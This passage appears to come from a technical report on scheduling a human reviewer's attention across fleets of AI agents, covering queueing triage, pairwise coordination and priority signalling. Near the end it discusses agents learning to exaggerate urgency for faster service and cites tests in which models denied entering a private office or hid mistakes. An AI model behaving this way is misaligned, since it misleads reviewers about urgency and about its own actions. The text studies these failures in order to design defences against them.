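Finding the best plan for a whole fleet soon becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. In the model of Wang and colleagues, a task with two units of work and a limit of three searches can be in up to 36 states. Four such tasks have about 1.7 million combined states, and ten have more than 3,000 trillion. The problem can be hard even without uncertainty. In *Scheduling Operator Assistance for Shared Autonomy in Multi-Robot Teams*, Cai, Dahiya and colleagues (2022) planned when one operator should help each robot, with every task's duration known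 in advance. They proved that finding the best schedule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their exact solver took about eight seconds for two robots with eight tasks each and nearly five minutes for three robots with fifteen each.

The Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP), which Wang and colleagues propose, solves only single tasks and pairs of tasks exactly. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i if it has a reviewer to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j if they share one. The price of sharing is

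price(i, j) = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

To estimate the total loss across the fleet, the controller adds the single-task losses and the additional losses for all pairs. In each period, it evaluates each possible plan by adding the immediate loss to the estimated loss from the situations that may follow. It carries out the plan with the lowest total, observes what happens and chooses again.

Suppose two agents have delay weights of 4 and 1, have finished their independent work and can learn nothing more by searching. The reviewer is available half the time, so an answer takes two periods on average. If each agent had its own reviewer, the total weighted delay would average 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10. With one shared reviewer, the agent with weight 4 goes first and still waits two periods on average, while the other waits four, so the total is 4 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 12. Sharing the reviewer therefore adds 2. In this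 situation, the increase always equals the smaller weight divided by the reviewer's availability.

If a third agent with a weight of 2 joins them, the penalties for the three pairs are 2, 4 and 2. They add up to 8, which is exactly the total penalty for having one reviewer instead of three. The penalties are lower when the agents have other work that doesn't depend on the reviewer's answer, because the reviewer may be able to answer both agents in a pair before either runs out of that work.

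Pair prices can fail to reflect a shortage that arises only in a larger group. Suppose the reviewer is always available and twelve agents each have nine periods of work. The reviewer can easily answer any two agents in time, so every pair price is zero at first, but can't answer all twelve within nine periods. The controller therefore rates asking now and asking later equally. If it breaks ties by waiting, the total cost is 163 instead of the optimal 114. PCP breaks ties in favour of answering a question, which gives the best result in this example.

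Wang and colleagues prove that PCP is optimal when at most two facts are still missing, and within a factor of two of optimal when no remaining search can succeed and every open question has to go to the reviewer. For other cases, where searching can still help, they have no general guarantee. They provide a test that can certify a bound for a particular group of tasks, but running it takes about as much computation as finding the best plan.

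### How much coordination saves

The main experiment covers 864 simulated portfolios, each a group of three or four tasks that share a reviewer. The portfolios vary in how much independent work they contain, how available the reviewer is, how likely a search is to succeed and how much it costs. They are small enough that the optimum can be computed, so the table shows how far each rule's cost exceeds it.

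| How the controller decides | Average excess | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method with all pair prices set to zero | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always asks, most urgent task first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Each agent finishes its work, searches once, then asks | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always asks, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules comes from choosing sensibly between searching, working and asking. Adding the price of shared attention saves only about another 1% on average in groups this small. However, the rule with zero prices ignores congestion only when it estimates future costs. A central controller still sends at most one new question per period and chooses which question the reviewer answers. Agents acting separately could do worse, and the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

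The prices matter most when the search cost is high. In portfolios of four tasks with no independent work and the highest search cost, the congestion-blind controller made 1.5 searches on average, while PCP and the optimal policy both made 2.7. A controller that counts only what a search saves the searching agent will search too little, because a successful search also frees the reviewer for the other agents.

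In simulations of larger portfolios, PCP's average saving over the congestion-blind controller rose with the number of tasks, from 2.3% with four to 12.1% with 48. The reviewer's availability didn't increase with the number of tasks, so more agents competed for the same attention. With 48 tasks, the reviewer answered about five fewer questions per portfolio under PCP than under the congestion-blind controller, and PCP took 44 milliseconds per decision. Nobody could compute the optimal plan at that size, so it is unknown how far PCP falls short of it.

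Wang and colleagues also had language-model agents carry out purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met a delivery limit the manager had not stated. A search returned six documents, including decoys such as drafts and outdated limits. A scripted reviewer always gave the correct limit. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, chose the correct supplier all 640 times. They recognised the limit in all 91 sets of documents that contained it and rejected the other 276 sets.

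There were ten portfolios of four tasks in each of four settings. The last column gives the saving that the mathematical model predicts.

| Reviewer available | Cost of a search | Cost with PCP | Cost ignoring congestion | Average saving | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 25% of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
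| 25% of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 11.2% | 9.4% |

Accounting for congestion made a substantial difference only when the reviewer was scarce and searches were expensive. When the reviewer was always available and searches were expensive, both controllers did the same as the rule that always asks: they sent every question to the reviewer without searching, one per period. When searches were inexpensive, the congestion-blind controller already searched often.

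The condition for searching explains the last row. Each task has a delay weight of 1, an answer costs 0.5, and a first search succeeds 24% of the time. For a single agent, the search is worth 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25), or 1.08, less than its cost of 1.5. But suppose all four agents have finished their work and the other three can get their answers only from the reviewer. A successful search then also removes three pair prices of 4 each, so searching is worth 0.24 × (4.5 + 12), or almost 4. PCP made 3.6 searches per portfolio and sent three questions, while the congestion-blind controller made no searches and sent four.

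The 11.2% is imprecise because savings varied widely between the ten portfolios, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. It is close to the model's prediction, but this doesn't test the model's main assumptions. The experimenters drew search results and the reviewer's availability from the model's own probabilities, and neither the agents nor the reviewer made mistakes.

### Wrong answers and wrong estimates

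Real reviewers sometimes give answers that don't settle the question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tested agents on simulated users who gave replies such as "Just go with your best guess" 20% of the time. Its method, which weighs the expected benefit of a question before asking, kept most of its advantage over the alternatives even though it didn't anticipate such replies. A pricing controller could allow for them. If one answer in five is useless, a reviewer who is available half the time is effectively available 40% of the time, and the price for the agents with weights 4 and 1 rises from 2 to 2.5.

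A wrong answer does more damage because the controller treats the question as settled. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for simulated users, 9% of the users' answers to agents' questions conflicted with the task. Attempts with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, and the others scored 0.29. In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

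An agent could have noticed that mismatch by looking at the site. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) proposes that an agent test a user's correction against what it can observe before relying on it. Checking takes the agent's time but none of the reviewer's, unless the answer fails the check and the agent has to ask again.

The controller also needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the reviewer is available. Wang and colleagues tested it with wrong estimates on 144 portfolios of four tasks. PCP's average excess over the optimum rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%. The worst results came from underestimating the reviewer's availability by 0.2, which raised the excess in one portfolio to 10.26%. The congestion-blind controller did better with that error, averaging 0.53%. Underestimating availability raises the price of sharing (from 2 to 3.3 in the example with weights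 4 and 1), so agents may search when they should ask. PCP did better when the estimated chance that the records contain the fact was halved, with an average excess of 0.64% compared with 4.02% for the congestion-blind controller.

Agents' own estimates can be further off than that. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini model, judging finished work, predicted success 77% of the time when the true rate was 22%. That figure is for whole tasks, not searches of records, but an agent similarly overconfident in its searches would look for too long or accept a decoy. Training may make agents' estimates more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent's stated confidence against whether its attempts succeed, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early sign of the outcome.

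The assumption that the reviewer appears at random is also unrealistic. Many people check in for a session, answer several questions in a row and leave. If an accountant clears the inbox at four o'clock each day, an agent that asks at three gets its answer at the same time as one that asks at nine, so an agent could spend most of the day looking for the answer itself before asking. The model also treats the missing facts as unrelated. If four agents need to know when the financial year starts, it counts four questions, though one answer would be enough for all of them.

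### Without a central controller

A company that runs all its agents on one platform can give them a controller. When agents from different vendors share an accountant, they usually have no controller, and they can't work out pair prices because they have no information about one another's tasks.

A shared inbox could handle part of this coordination by showing each agent how much its question would delay the others. When every waiting question needs the reviewer and the agents have no other work, this weighted delay depends only on the questions' delay weights and the reviewer's availability. Suppose questions with weights of 2 and 1 are waiting for a reviewer who is available half the time, and an agent is considering asking a question with a weight of 4. The reviewer would answer the new question first and delay the other two by two periods each, for a weighted delay of 2 × 2 + 1 × 2,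 or 6. The agent could weigh that figure against doing another search, without learning anything about the other tasks. The figure would be too high if the waiting agents had other work to do or were likely to withdraw their questions.

A Whittle index would also need only one number from each agent. Under either method, agents from different vendors would have to report honestly how urgent their tasks are, but each would get faster answers by exaggerating. Making agents bid for the reviewer's time doesn't by itself remove that incentive. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem because their controller already has every task's true delay weight.

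## Triage: which case is answered first

Several cases will sometimes wait for the same person, whatever rule agents use to decide whether to escalate. Triage means choosing which case is answered first and, in a team, which reviewer answers it. Because the agents have already sent their escalations by then, changing the order does little to reduce the total work, but it can change whether a case waits three minutes or thirty.

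### Two urgent cases among eighteen

Suppose the reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour receives 18, two of them urgent. If the reviewer answers in order of arrival, cases wait 27 minutes on average. A warning about a payment that leaves in twenty minutes will often be opened too late because it sits behind questions about chart styles, a problem called crowding out. If the reviewer instead takes urgent cases first, but always finishes the current case, urgent cases wait 3 minutes on average and the rest wait 30.

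The average wait over all 18 cases is still 27 minutes, because the 16 routine cases each wait three minutes longer and the two urgent ones each wait 24 minutes less. If a minute's delay does ten times as much harm to an urgent case as to a routine one, the total harm from waiting falls by 44%.

The formula behind these figures comes from Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, which had in mind urgent and routine messages on a crowded communication channel:

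wait = W₀ / ((1 − A) × (1 − B))

W₀ is the average time until the reviewer finishes the case in hand. A is the load from higher-priority cases, and B is that load plus the load from cases of the same priority. Our reviewer is busy 90% of the time and, when busy, needs an average of three more minutes to finish the current case, so W₀ is 2.7 minutes. For urgent cases, A is 0 and B is 0.1, so the average wait is 2.7/0.9, or 3 minutes. For routine cases, A is 0.1 and B is 0.9, so the average wait is 2.7/(0.9 × 0.1), or 30 minutes.

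Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, derives the formula by adding up everything a new case has to wait for. A routine case's 30-minute wait consists of 2.7 minutes for the case being handled, 24 for routine cases already waiting, 0.3 for urgent cases already waiting, and 3 for urgent cases that arrive later but are answered first.

The reviewer could also set aside a routine case as soon as an urgent one arrives. If the reviewer could resume without losing anything, urgent cases would wait only 20 seconds and routine ones would take 20 seconds longer. But if resuming a case takes two minutes, the 1.6 interruptions an hour would use more than half of the reviewer's six spare minutes. Interrupting therefore makes sense mainly when a delay of minutes matters, as with the payment.

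### Cost of delay and deadlines

Urgency alone doesn't give the best order when some cases take longer than others. Suppose one decision takes ten minutes and loses 4 units for each minute until it is settled, while another takes two minutes and loses 1 unit per minute. Answering the more urgent one first loses 4 × 10 + 1 × 12 = 52 units in total, while answering the quicker one first loses 1 × 2 + 4 × 12 = 50.

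The general rule is to divide the harm each case suffers per minute of delay by the minutes the reviewer needs to handle it, and to start with the highest result. Here that gives 1/2 for the quick case and 4/10 for the long one, so the quick case goes first. *Queueing Systems*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Odoni, 2006), gives the theorem that this ranking minimises the total expected harm from delay when each class of cases has a fixed priority. If delay is equally bad for every case, the rule reduces to answering the shortest first. Suppose half of the 18 hourly cases take one minute and half take five. Answered in order of arrival, they wait 19.5 minutes on average. Answering the short ones first reduces the average to 12.6 minutes, and the long ones wait only about three and a half minutes more.

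The theorem assumes that each minute of delay does as much harm as the last. Often the harm per minute rises, as when a fault spreads from server to server. The generalised version of the rule uses each case's harm per minute at its present age, and it approaches the best possible result in very large systems that run near full capacity. In smaller systems it can choose badly because it ignores how the harm is about to rise. *LookAhead* (2026) derives a policy that takes this into account and reports that it does significantly better in simulations. If two kinds of cases take equally long and their harm rises in the same way, the reviewer should answer in order of arrival, as *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) points out.

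Deadlines are an extreme case of rising harm from delay. The payment warning, for example, loses almost all its value at one moment. In 1955 the operations researcher James Jackson proved that if all the cases are already waiting, answering them in order of deadline, earliest first, minimises the worst lateness. This order therefore meets every deadline if any order can.

That guarantee disappears when the reviewer can't finish every case on time. Suppose three cases take ten minutes each and are due in 12, 15 and 25 minutes. A reviewer who takes them in deadline order finishes them after 10, 20 and 30 minutes and meets only the first deadline. Skipping the second case, which can't be finished on time after the first, lets the reviewer meet two. The rule also ignores the stakes, so a question about chart style due in ten minutes goes ahead of one about a customer's records due in fifteen.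 Earliest deadline first works well when the reviewer has time for every case and the cases matter about equally.

All these rules assume that each case needs the reviewer. If agents might still find answers themselves, the best order can depend on the whole set of tasks, as Wang, Liu and Wang's three-task example showed.

### Uncertain cases that a reviewer can't improve

When the reviewer can't get to every case, the aim changes from reducing delay to choosing the cases where an answer does the most good. Picking the cases the agents are least sure about may not achieve this, because the reviewer may be no better than the agents at judging them, as in Madras and colleagues' melanoma example.

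Even a reviewer who knows more than the agent may not change the decision. Suppose an agent can pay an invoice or hold it, and that paying a fraudulent invoice costs 100 while holding a genuine one costs 5. The agent should hold any invoice with more than about a 5% chance of fraud.

The agent puts the first invoice at 30% and holds it. A review would move that figure to 60% or 10%, but the agent should hold the invoice in both cases, so the review is worth nothing. The agent puts the second invoice at 4% and pays it. A review has an 80% chance of clearing this invoice and a 20% chance of raising the figure to 20%, in which case holding it avoids an expected loss of 16. That review is worth 0.2 × 16, or 3.2. Only the second invoice is worth reviewing, even though the agent was more confident about it (96%) than about the first (70%).

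In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) use the term boundary regret for the gain from switching to the best action, given the reviewer's answer, instead of keeping the original one. The value of asking is the average of this gain over the answers the reviewer might give. If reviews differ in length, it makes sense to rank cases by this value per minute of the reviewer's time.

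They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an AI classifier and five radiologists, each of whom looked for five conditions, giving 25 pairs of reader and task. The majority view of the other four radiologists counted as the correct answer. Each ranking method chose which 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the images to send to the reader, using only what was known beforehand. The researchers then measured how much the final decisions improved. The table gives the improvement per 100 images when the reader saw 20 of them. In the first row, one unit is one more correct decision.

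| Which errors matter | Boundary regret | Closeness to changing the decision | Uncertainty | Reader's extra information | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 16.4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 7.6 |
| Missed disease counts five times | 19.1 | 18.9 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 10.9 |
| False alarm counts five times | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The second method ranks images by how close the classifier's estimate is to the point where the decision would flip. When both kinds of error count equally, that point is 50%, so the method picks the same images as ranking by uncertainty. Boundary regret beat it in that case in 20 to 25 of the 25 pairs, depending on the budget. When missed disease counted five times as much as false alarms, the two methods mostly tied, and at the 50% budget, boundary regret won seven pairs and lost nine. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed disease,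 boundary regret had no advantage.

In that last setting, review was nearly useless however the researchers allocated it. Among the tenth of images where the reader disagreed most with the classifier, 97% had a boundary regret of zero. The readers knew as much as before, but their opinions almost never justified a different decision. Choosing images by how much the reader would add to the prediction, a natural measure of expertise, did only slightly better than chance even with equal errors.

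In the experiment, reviewing half the images added 33 correct decisions per 100 when all errors counted equally, so the classifier must have been wrong about at least a third of them. A better classifier would leave less to gain from clever ranking. The score also depends on well-calibrated estimates. In a simulation, a systematic error in the model's estimates made the score positive for about half the cases in which review was worthless. For a fleet of overconfident agents, ranking cases by how close the decision is to changing may be safer, since it doesn't require predicting what the reviewer will say.

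Some cases should reach a person even when the answer is predictable, because the agent lacks the authority to act or because the system needs feedback on its accuracy. A ranking by boundary regret would put many of these cases last, so a fleet needs separate rules for them.

### Low-priority cases that never get an answer

Strict priorities can leave some cases waiting forever, which queueing theorists call starvation. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour receives 24: two urgent, 16 routine and six low-priority. Urgent cases wait a little over three minutes and routine ones wait 33 minutes. Handling both leaves time for only two low-priority cases an hour, so the backlog grows by four an hour and reaches 32 by the end of an eight-hour day.

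The 1954 paper stated that its formula held even under permanent overload. Cobham (1955), in *Letter to the Editor—Priority Assignment*, withdrew that claim after another researcher noticed the mistake. In the corrected treatment that Odoni presents, the classes that fit within capacity have finite waits, while waits for the others grow without limit.

The usual way to keep low-priority cases from waiting indefinitely is ageing, which raises a case's priority the longer it waits. For example, urgent cases could start with 90 points and routine ones with none, and every case could gain a point a minute. A routine case would then stay ahead of any urgent case that arrived more than 90 minutes after it. A cap on waiting has a similar purpose. The Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, sets a maximum wait of four hours even for its least urgent class, according to *Risk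 of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients*.

Ageing helps with bursts and bad luck, but it doesn't add capacity. With 24 arrivals an hour, the backlog still grows by four, and once old routine cases outrank new urgent ones, the urgent ones also wait longer and longer. Under a lasting overload, some cases have to leave the queue unanswered. It is better to choose those cases deliberately and have the agent fall back on a safe default than to leave them waiting at the bottom of the queue.

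Ageing guarantees that a person will eventually look at the cases at the bottom of the queue. This matters because one of them may be an urgent case that somebody misjudged, although a correctly labelled chart question doesn't become important by being old.

### What wrong triage does in hospitals

Such misjudgments are common in emergency departments. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 American hospitals and estimated that nurses gave about a third of patients the wrong priority. The triage system identified 66% of critically ill patients.

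In a follow-up, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) measured the delays for 5,929 patients with bleeding around the brain, a torn aorta or a severe heart attack. Nurses had ranked 37% of them too low. The table gives the adjusted time from arrival until a doctor ordered each step.

| Condition and step | Correct priority | Priority too low |
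|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain: scan | 12.8 minutes | 15.2 minutes |
| Bleeding around the brain: blood-pressure drug | 85.0 minutes | 118.3 minutes |
| Torn aorta: scan | 37.2 minutes | 46.1 minutes |
| Torn aorta: beta blocker | 30.7 minutes | 48.3 minutes |

Patients with a torn aorta whom nurses had ranked too low also stayed in the department 64 minutes longer. The low ranking may not have caused all of the extra time, because fewer than half of these patients complained of chest pain, and misleading symptoms make a patient harder for the doctor to diagnose as well as for the nurse to rank.

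Priority made less than a minute's difference for heart attack patients. All 21 hospitals let nurses order a rapid heart tracing for anyone who might be having a heart attack, so those patients got the decisive test within about five minutes whatever their priority. The equivalent for a fleet would be an automatic hold on any payment to newly changed bank details, so the money isn't sent even if the warning is given the wrong priority.

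Software can also do the ranking. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,252 chest scans from before and after a Chicago hospital installed a tool that moves suspected blood clots in the lung to the front of the queue. During working hours, reports on patients who had clots took 47 minutes with the tool, down from 69. At nights and weekends, when scans arrived more slowly and there was less of a queue to reorder, the saving was under three minutes and could have been chance. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods may have contributed to the results, and the researchers had to discard almost a third of the scans because of impossible timestamps.

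A tool that moves one kind of urgent case up the queue delays the other kinds. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) simulated a radiologist at a load of 0.8 who reads brain scans for two kinds of stroke, only one of which has a detection tool. As they raised the tool's sensitivity, it also flagged more patients who didn't have that kind of stroke. Patients who did have it saved the most time when about 20% of the others were falsely flagged, but patients with the other kind of stroke then waited up to 15 minutes longer than without the tool. With still more false alarms, the time saved shrank and the delay grew to about 50 minutes. In a fleet where only some agents can flag a case as urgent, the other agents' urgent cases would be delayed in the same way, even if every agent flagged honestly.

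Triage can allow for mistakes of this kind. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) propose ranking each case by the average harm that delay causes among cases with the same label. Suppose a minute's delay causes 10 units of harm for a truly urgent case and 1 for a routine one, but only 40% of cases labelled "urgent" are urgent. The average for that label is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1, or 4.6, so a case known to have a value of 5 should go first. They prove that a rule of this form is close to the best possible when reviewers are nearly at capacity. The rule uses the harm from delay at each case's current age, so it needs no separate adjustment for ageing. In a simulation of content moderation with ten classes of comments, it beat the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by trial and error.

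### Choosing who answers

When there are several reviewers, sending each case to whoever is best at it soon fills one person's day. Suppose a senior lawyer and a junior one each have time for one case. The senior would be right 95% of the time on the first case and 90% on the second, and the junior 90% and 60%. If the senior takes the first case and the junior takes the second, the expected number of correct answers is 1.55. Swapping the cases raises it to 1.80, because the senior's advantage is greater on the second.

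*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, an early system that takes this into account. DeCCaF estimates how likely each person is to judge each case correctly, then searches for the assignment of a whole batch that minimises the expected loss from mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit. It can learn from ordinary records in which only one person judged each case, whereas most earlier methods required every person to have judged every case.

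The researchers tested it on bank account applications with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. It reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than an earlier method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms mattered least, it did no better than random assignment.

Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may give the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose success rate then drops even though their skill hasn't changed. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare them fairly and to notice when their abilities change.

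DeCCaF learns from past records before it starts assigning cases, while the method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) learns who is good at what as it assigns them. Each person or AI model has a fixed long-run share of the cases. For each case, the best policy subtracts a number from each one's chance of being right and picks the highest result. The number reflects how scarce each reviewer's attention is, so it is highest for those who would otherwise be chosen most often.

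The system approximates the price with a running count. For a specialist with a 10% share, the count rises by 0.9 with each case the specialist receives and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes elsewhere, but never below zero. In the main experiments, the price is half the count. One case therefore puts the specialist at a 45-percentage-point disadvantage, which wears off after nine cases go elsewhere. Because every specialist keeps receiving a share of cases, the system keeps learning about all of them, and deliberate experimentation added little.

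On all the datasets tested, this method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares. One experiment paired a human annotator with an image classifier, while most of the others used only AI models. Assigning cases in batches of 100 improved the results slightly more, but each case then has to wait for its batch to fill. The system also receives the right answer immediately after every decision, which rarely happens with a contract or a business judgment.

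Someone can receive the right share of cases over a month and still have thirty waiting on Monday morning, so a fleet has to weigh each person's skill against the length of their queue. Suppose a mistake does 100 units of harm, an expert who is right 95% of the time is free in 40 minutes, and a colleague who is right 85% of the time is free now. Waiting for the expert reduces the expected harm from a mistake by 10 units, so it is worthwhile only if each minute of delay does less than 0.25 units of harm. It may therefore be best to send the most urgent cases to whoever is free and save the expert's time for difficult cases that can wait.

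## Priority signals and how they lose their meaning

A priority signal is anything an agent uses to indicate how urgent or important its escalation is, such as a red flag in the inbox or the remark "this blocks the release". Triage depends on these signals because often only the agent has seen what is at stake. In Anthropic's workforce study, the engineer who compared agents to small children complained that the juice box request is "voiced with the same level of concern" as the cut finger. Hochstein sees this as poor teamwork and points to *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), in which the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues argued that an automated teammate needs a model of what the people around it believe and intend. An agent without such a model can report how badly it is stuck, but not whether the engineer has a more serious problem to deal with.

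### How marking spreads

The reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour and receives 18 an hour, two of them urgent. If agents mark only the urgent cases, those wait 3 minutes and the rest wait 30. The table shows what happens as agents mark routine cases too. The last column gives the reduction in harm compared with answering in order of arrival, assuming a minute's delay does ten times as much harm in a truly urgent case as in a routine one.

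| Routine cases marked urgent, out of 16 | Wait with a mark | Wait without a mark | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes | 44% |
| 8 | 5.4 minutes | 54 minutes | 40% |
| 12 | 9 minutes | 90 minutes | 33% |
| 15 | 18 minutes | 180 minutes | 17% |
| 16 | 27 minutes | – | 0% |

At this load, an unmarked case always waits ten times as long as a marked one, so every sender gets a faster answer by marking, whatever the others do. The incentive to mark also grows as marking spreads. When agents mark 15 of the 16 routine cases, the remaining one waits three hours. Once they mark everything, all cases wait 27 minutes again.

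Even with half the routine cases marked as priority, the reviewer avoids nearly as much harm as with honest marks. Most of the loss comes when the last few honest senders start marking their routine cases too. The average wait is 27 minutes in every row, so a manager who tracks only that would miss the loss.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision. They proved that, under standard assumptions, the sender reveals only which band of values the truth lies in.

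Suppose cases are spread evenly over an urgency scale from 0 to 100. The reviewer wants to treat each case according to its true urgency, while each agent wants its own case treated as 10 points more urgent than it is. Exact scores can't stay reliable, because agents would add points, the reviewer would subtract them, and agents would add more. But the messages "below 30" and "30 or above" can stay reliable. The reviewer treats every case in a band as having that band's average urgency, which is 15 for the lower band and 65 for the upper. An agent whose case is at exactly 30 wants it treated as 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Agents with more urgent cases prefer the upper message and agents with less urgent ones prefer the lower, so no agent gains by lying.

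If agents want only 2 extra points, the scale can support five bands, but the top band covers everything from 64 to 100, so the scale is coarsest where the reviewer most needs detail. If agents want 25 or more extra points, their messages carry no information.

Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extreme cases of communication between a sender and a receiver. If both want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything, but if their interests are directly opposed, the sender's messages carry no information. Even shared interests don't guarantee honest signals. If a reviewer has learned to ignore priority marks, agents have no reason to choose them carefully, and as long as agents mark carelessly, the reviewer is right to ignore the marks.

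### Why an AI agent would exaggerate

Training can make an AI agent act as if it wants a quick answer, even if it has no interest of its own in one. If training rewards finished tasks, and the word "urgent" brings faster answers, the model will learn to use the word more often, even if it has no information about other agents. Cheap talk then describes the outcome well, although nobody intended to deceive the reviewer.

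An agent that sees only its own task may also overuse "urgent" without saying anything false. Its question may block all of its work, but 36 agents can truthfully report the same thing at once. Other agents may be bad at judging severity.

These causes lead to different patterns. An agent that has learned to exaggerate severity for faster service is likely to do it more when the queue is long, because it has more to gain. An agent that misjudges severity is likely to overstate it even when the queue is empty. If an agent overstates severity because it sees only its own case, showing it the other waiting cases should help.

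### How well models judge severity

There is little direct evidence, and the closest comes from mental health screening. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had language models label text as "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". On 161 responses from a safety benchmark, a single call to a model wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe responses as unsafe. A system that repeated the call until one label was clearly ahead wrongly flagged 9.5%, and missed about as many unsafe responses as the single call did. Some of a model's alarms are therefore random errors that another call would have reversed.

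The improvement is at most ten cases. The error rates also leave out every case the system escalated, so part of the gain may come from escalating the hard ones.

In the triage example, a false alarm rate of 15.9% would add about 2.5 false marks an hour to the two genuine ones. Fewer than half of all marks would be genuine, even though no agent had a reason to exaggerate. Marked cases would still wait only about three and a half minutes, so honest mistakes at this rate do little damage to triage. A reward for marking can do more damage because it can push agents to the bottom of the table.

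Asking a model repeatedly doesn't correct it if it is consistently wrong. Karnam and Joshi guarantee that the system will probably not reject the label the model would give most often, but that label may be wrong, as Saketos and colleagues' tests on medical questions showed.

Agents can also understate a problem. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they read about a situation, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. Still, making priority marks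 harder to use doesn't help when an agent fails to mark a danger because it doesn't recognise it, or plays down the consequences of a mistake it is hiding.

### Limited marks and sender records

The simplest defence against inflation is to let each agent mark only a fixed number of escalations as urgent. An agent that has used all its marks can still escalate, which it couldn't do under a cap on all escalations. Each mark used now leaves one fewer for later, which discourages waste, and nobody has to judge whether each mark was justified.

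But urgent cases aren't spread evenly across agents. Suppose 36 agents share the reviewer and each gets one mark a day. In eight hours, 16 urgent cases arise. If they fall on agents at random, about 13 agents will have at least one, and some will have two or more. About three urgent cases will go unmarked and wait about 35 minutes. The other 23 agents will have a mark left at the end of the day and no reason to save it. A shared pool of marks would handle the uneven spread better, but the agents that asked early could use it up.

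Reviewers can instead give more weight to senders whose past marks were accurate. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng's rule ranks each label by the average harm that delay causes among cases with that label, and it also works for individual senders. If delay causes 10 units of harm a minute in urgent cases and 1 in routine ones, the average for a sender's marked cases is 9.1 when 90% of them are urgent and 2.8 when only 20% are. An agent that marks every case as urgent therefore soon gets little benefit from doing so.

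Each agent in this fleet has an urgent case about once every two working days, so it needs about a month to build a record of ten genuine urgent marks, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. Pooling the records of all copies of a model builds a record faster, but one badly configured copy then discredits the rest. An agent with a poor record will also be slow to get attention when it does have an emergency.

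Someone has to decide afterwards whether each case in a record was urgent, and that may be impossible if the reviewer acted on the warning. If an engineer restarts a server ten minutes after an alert, nobody learns whether the server would have failed otherwise. The record must also include urgent cases that an agent left unmarked, or it will reward agents for not flagging them.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

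An agent could state the probability that its case is urgent instead of marking it. A scoring rule then penalises the agent according to how far that figure was from the outcome. One standard version, the Brier score, sets the penalty at

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the case proved urgent and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent believes the probability is 20%. If it says so, its expected penalty is 0.16. If it says 90%, the expected penalty is about 0.65. Any figure other than 20% makes the expected penalty worse, so an agent that cares only about the score will be honest.

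An agent that also benefits from faster answers will exaggerate. Let g be the benefit, in the same units as the penalty, of raising the stated probability from 0 to 1. If the benefit rises linearly with the stated probability, the agent does best by adding g/2 to its true estimate. If g is 0.2, it adds 10 percentage points.

This is much less harmful than cheap talk, because a reviewer who knows g can subtract the 10 points. Only estimates above 90% become indistinguishable, since the agent reports them all as 100%. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range of cases, from senders who can withhold information but can't lie to senders who can lie freely. A scoring rule falls between these because it allows agents to lie but penalizes them for it.

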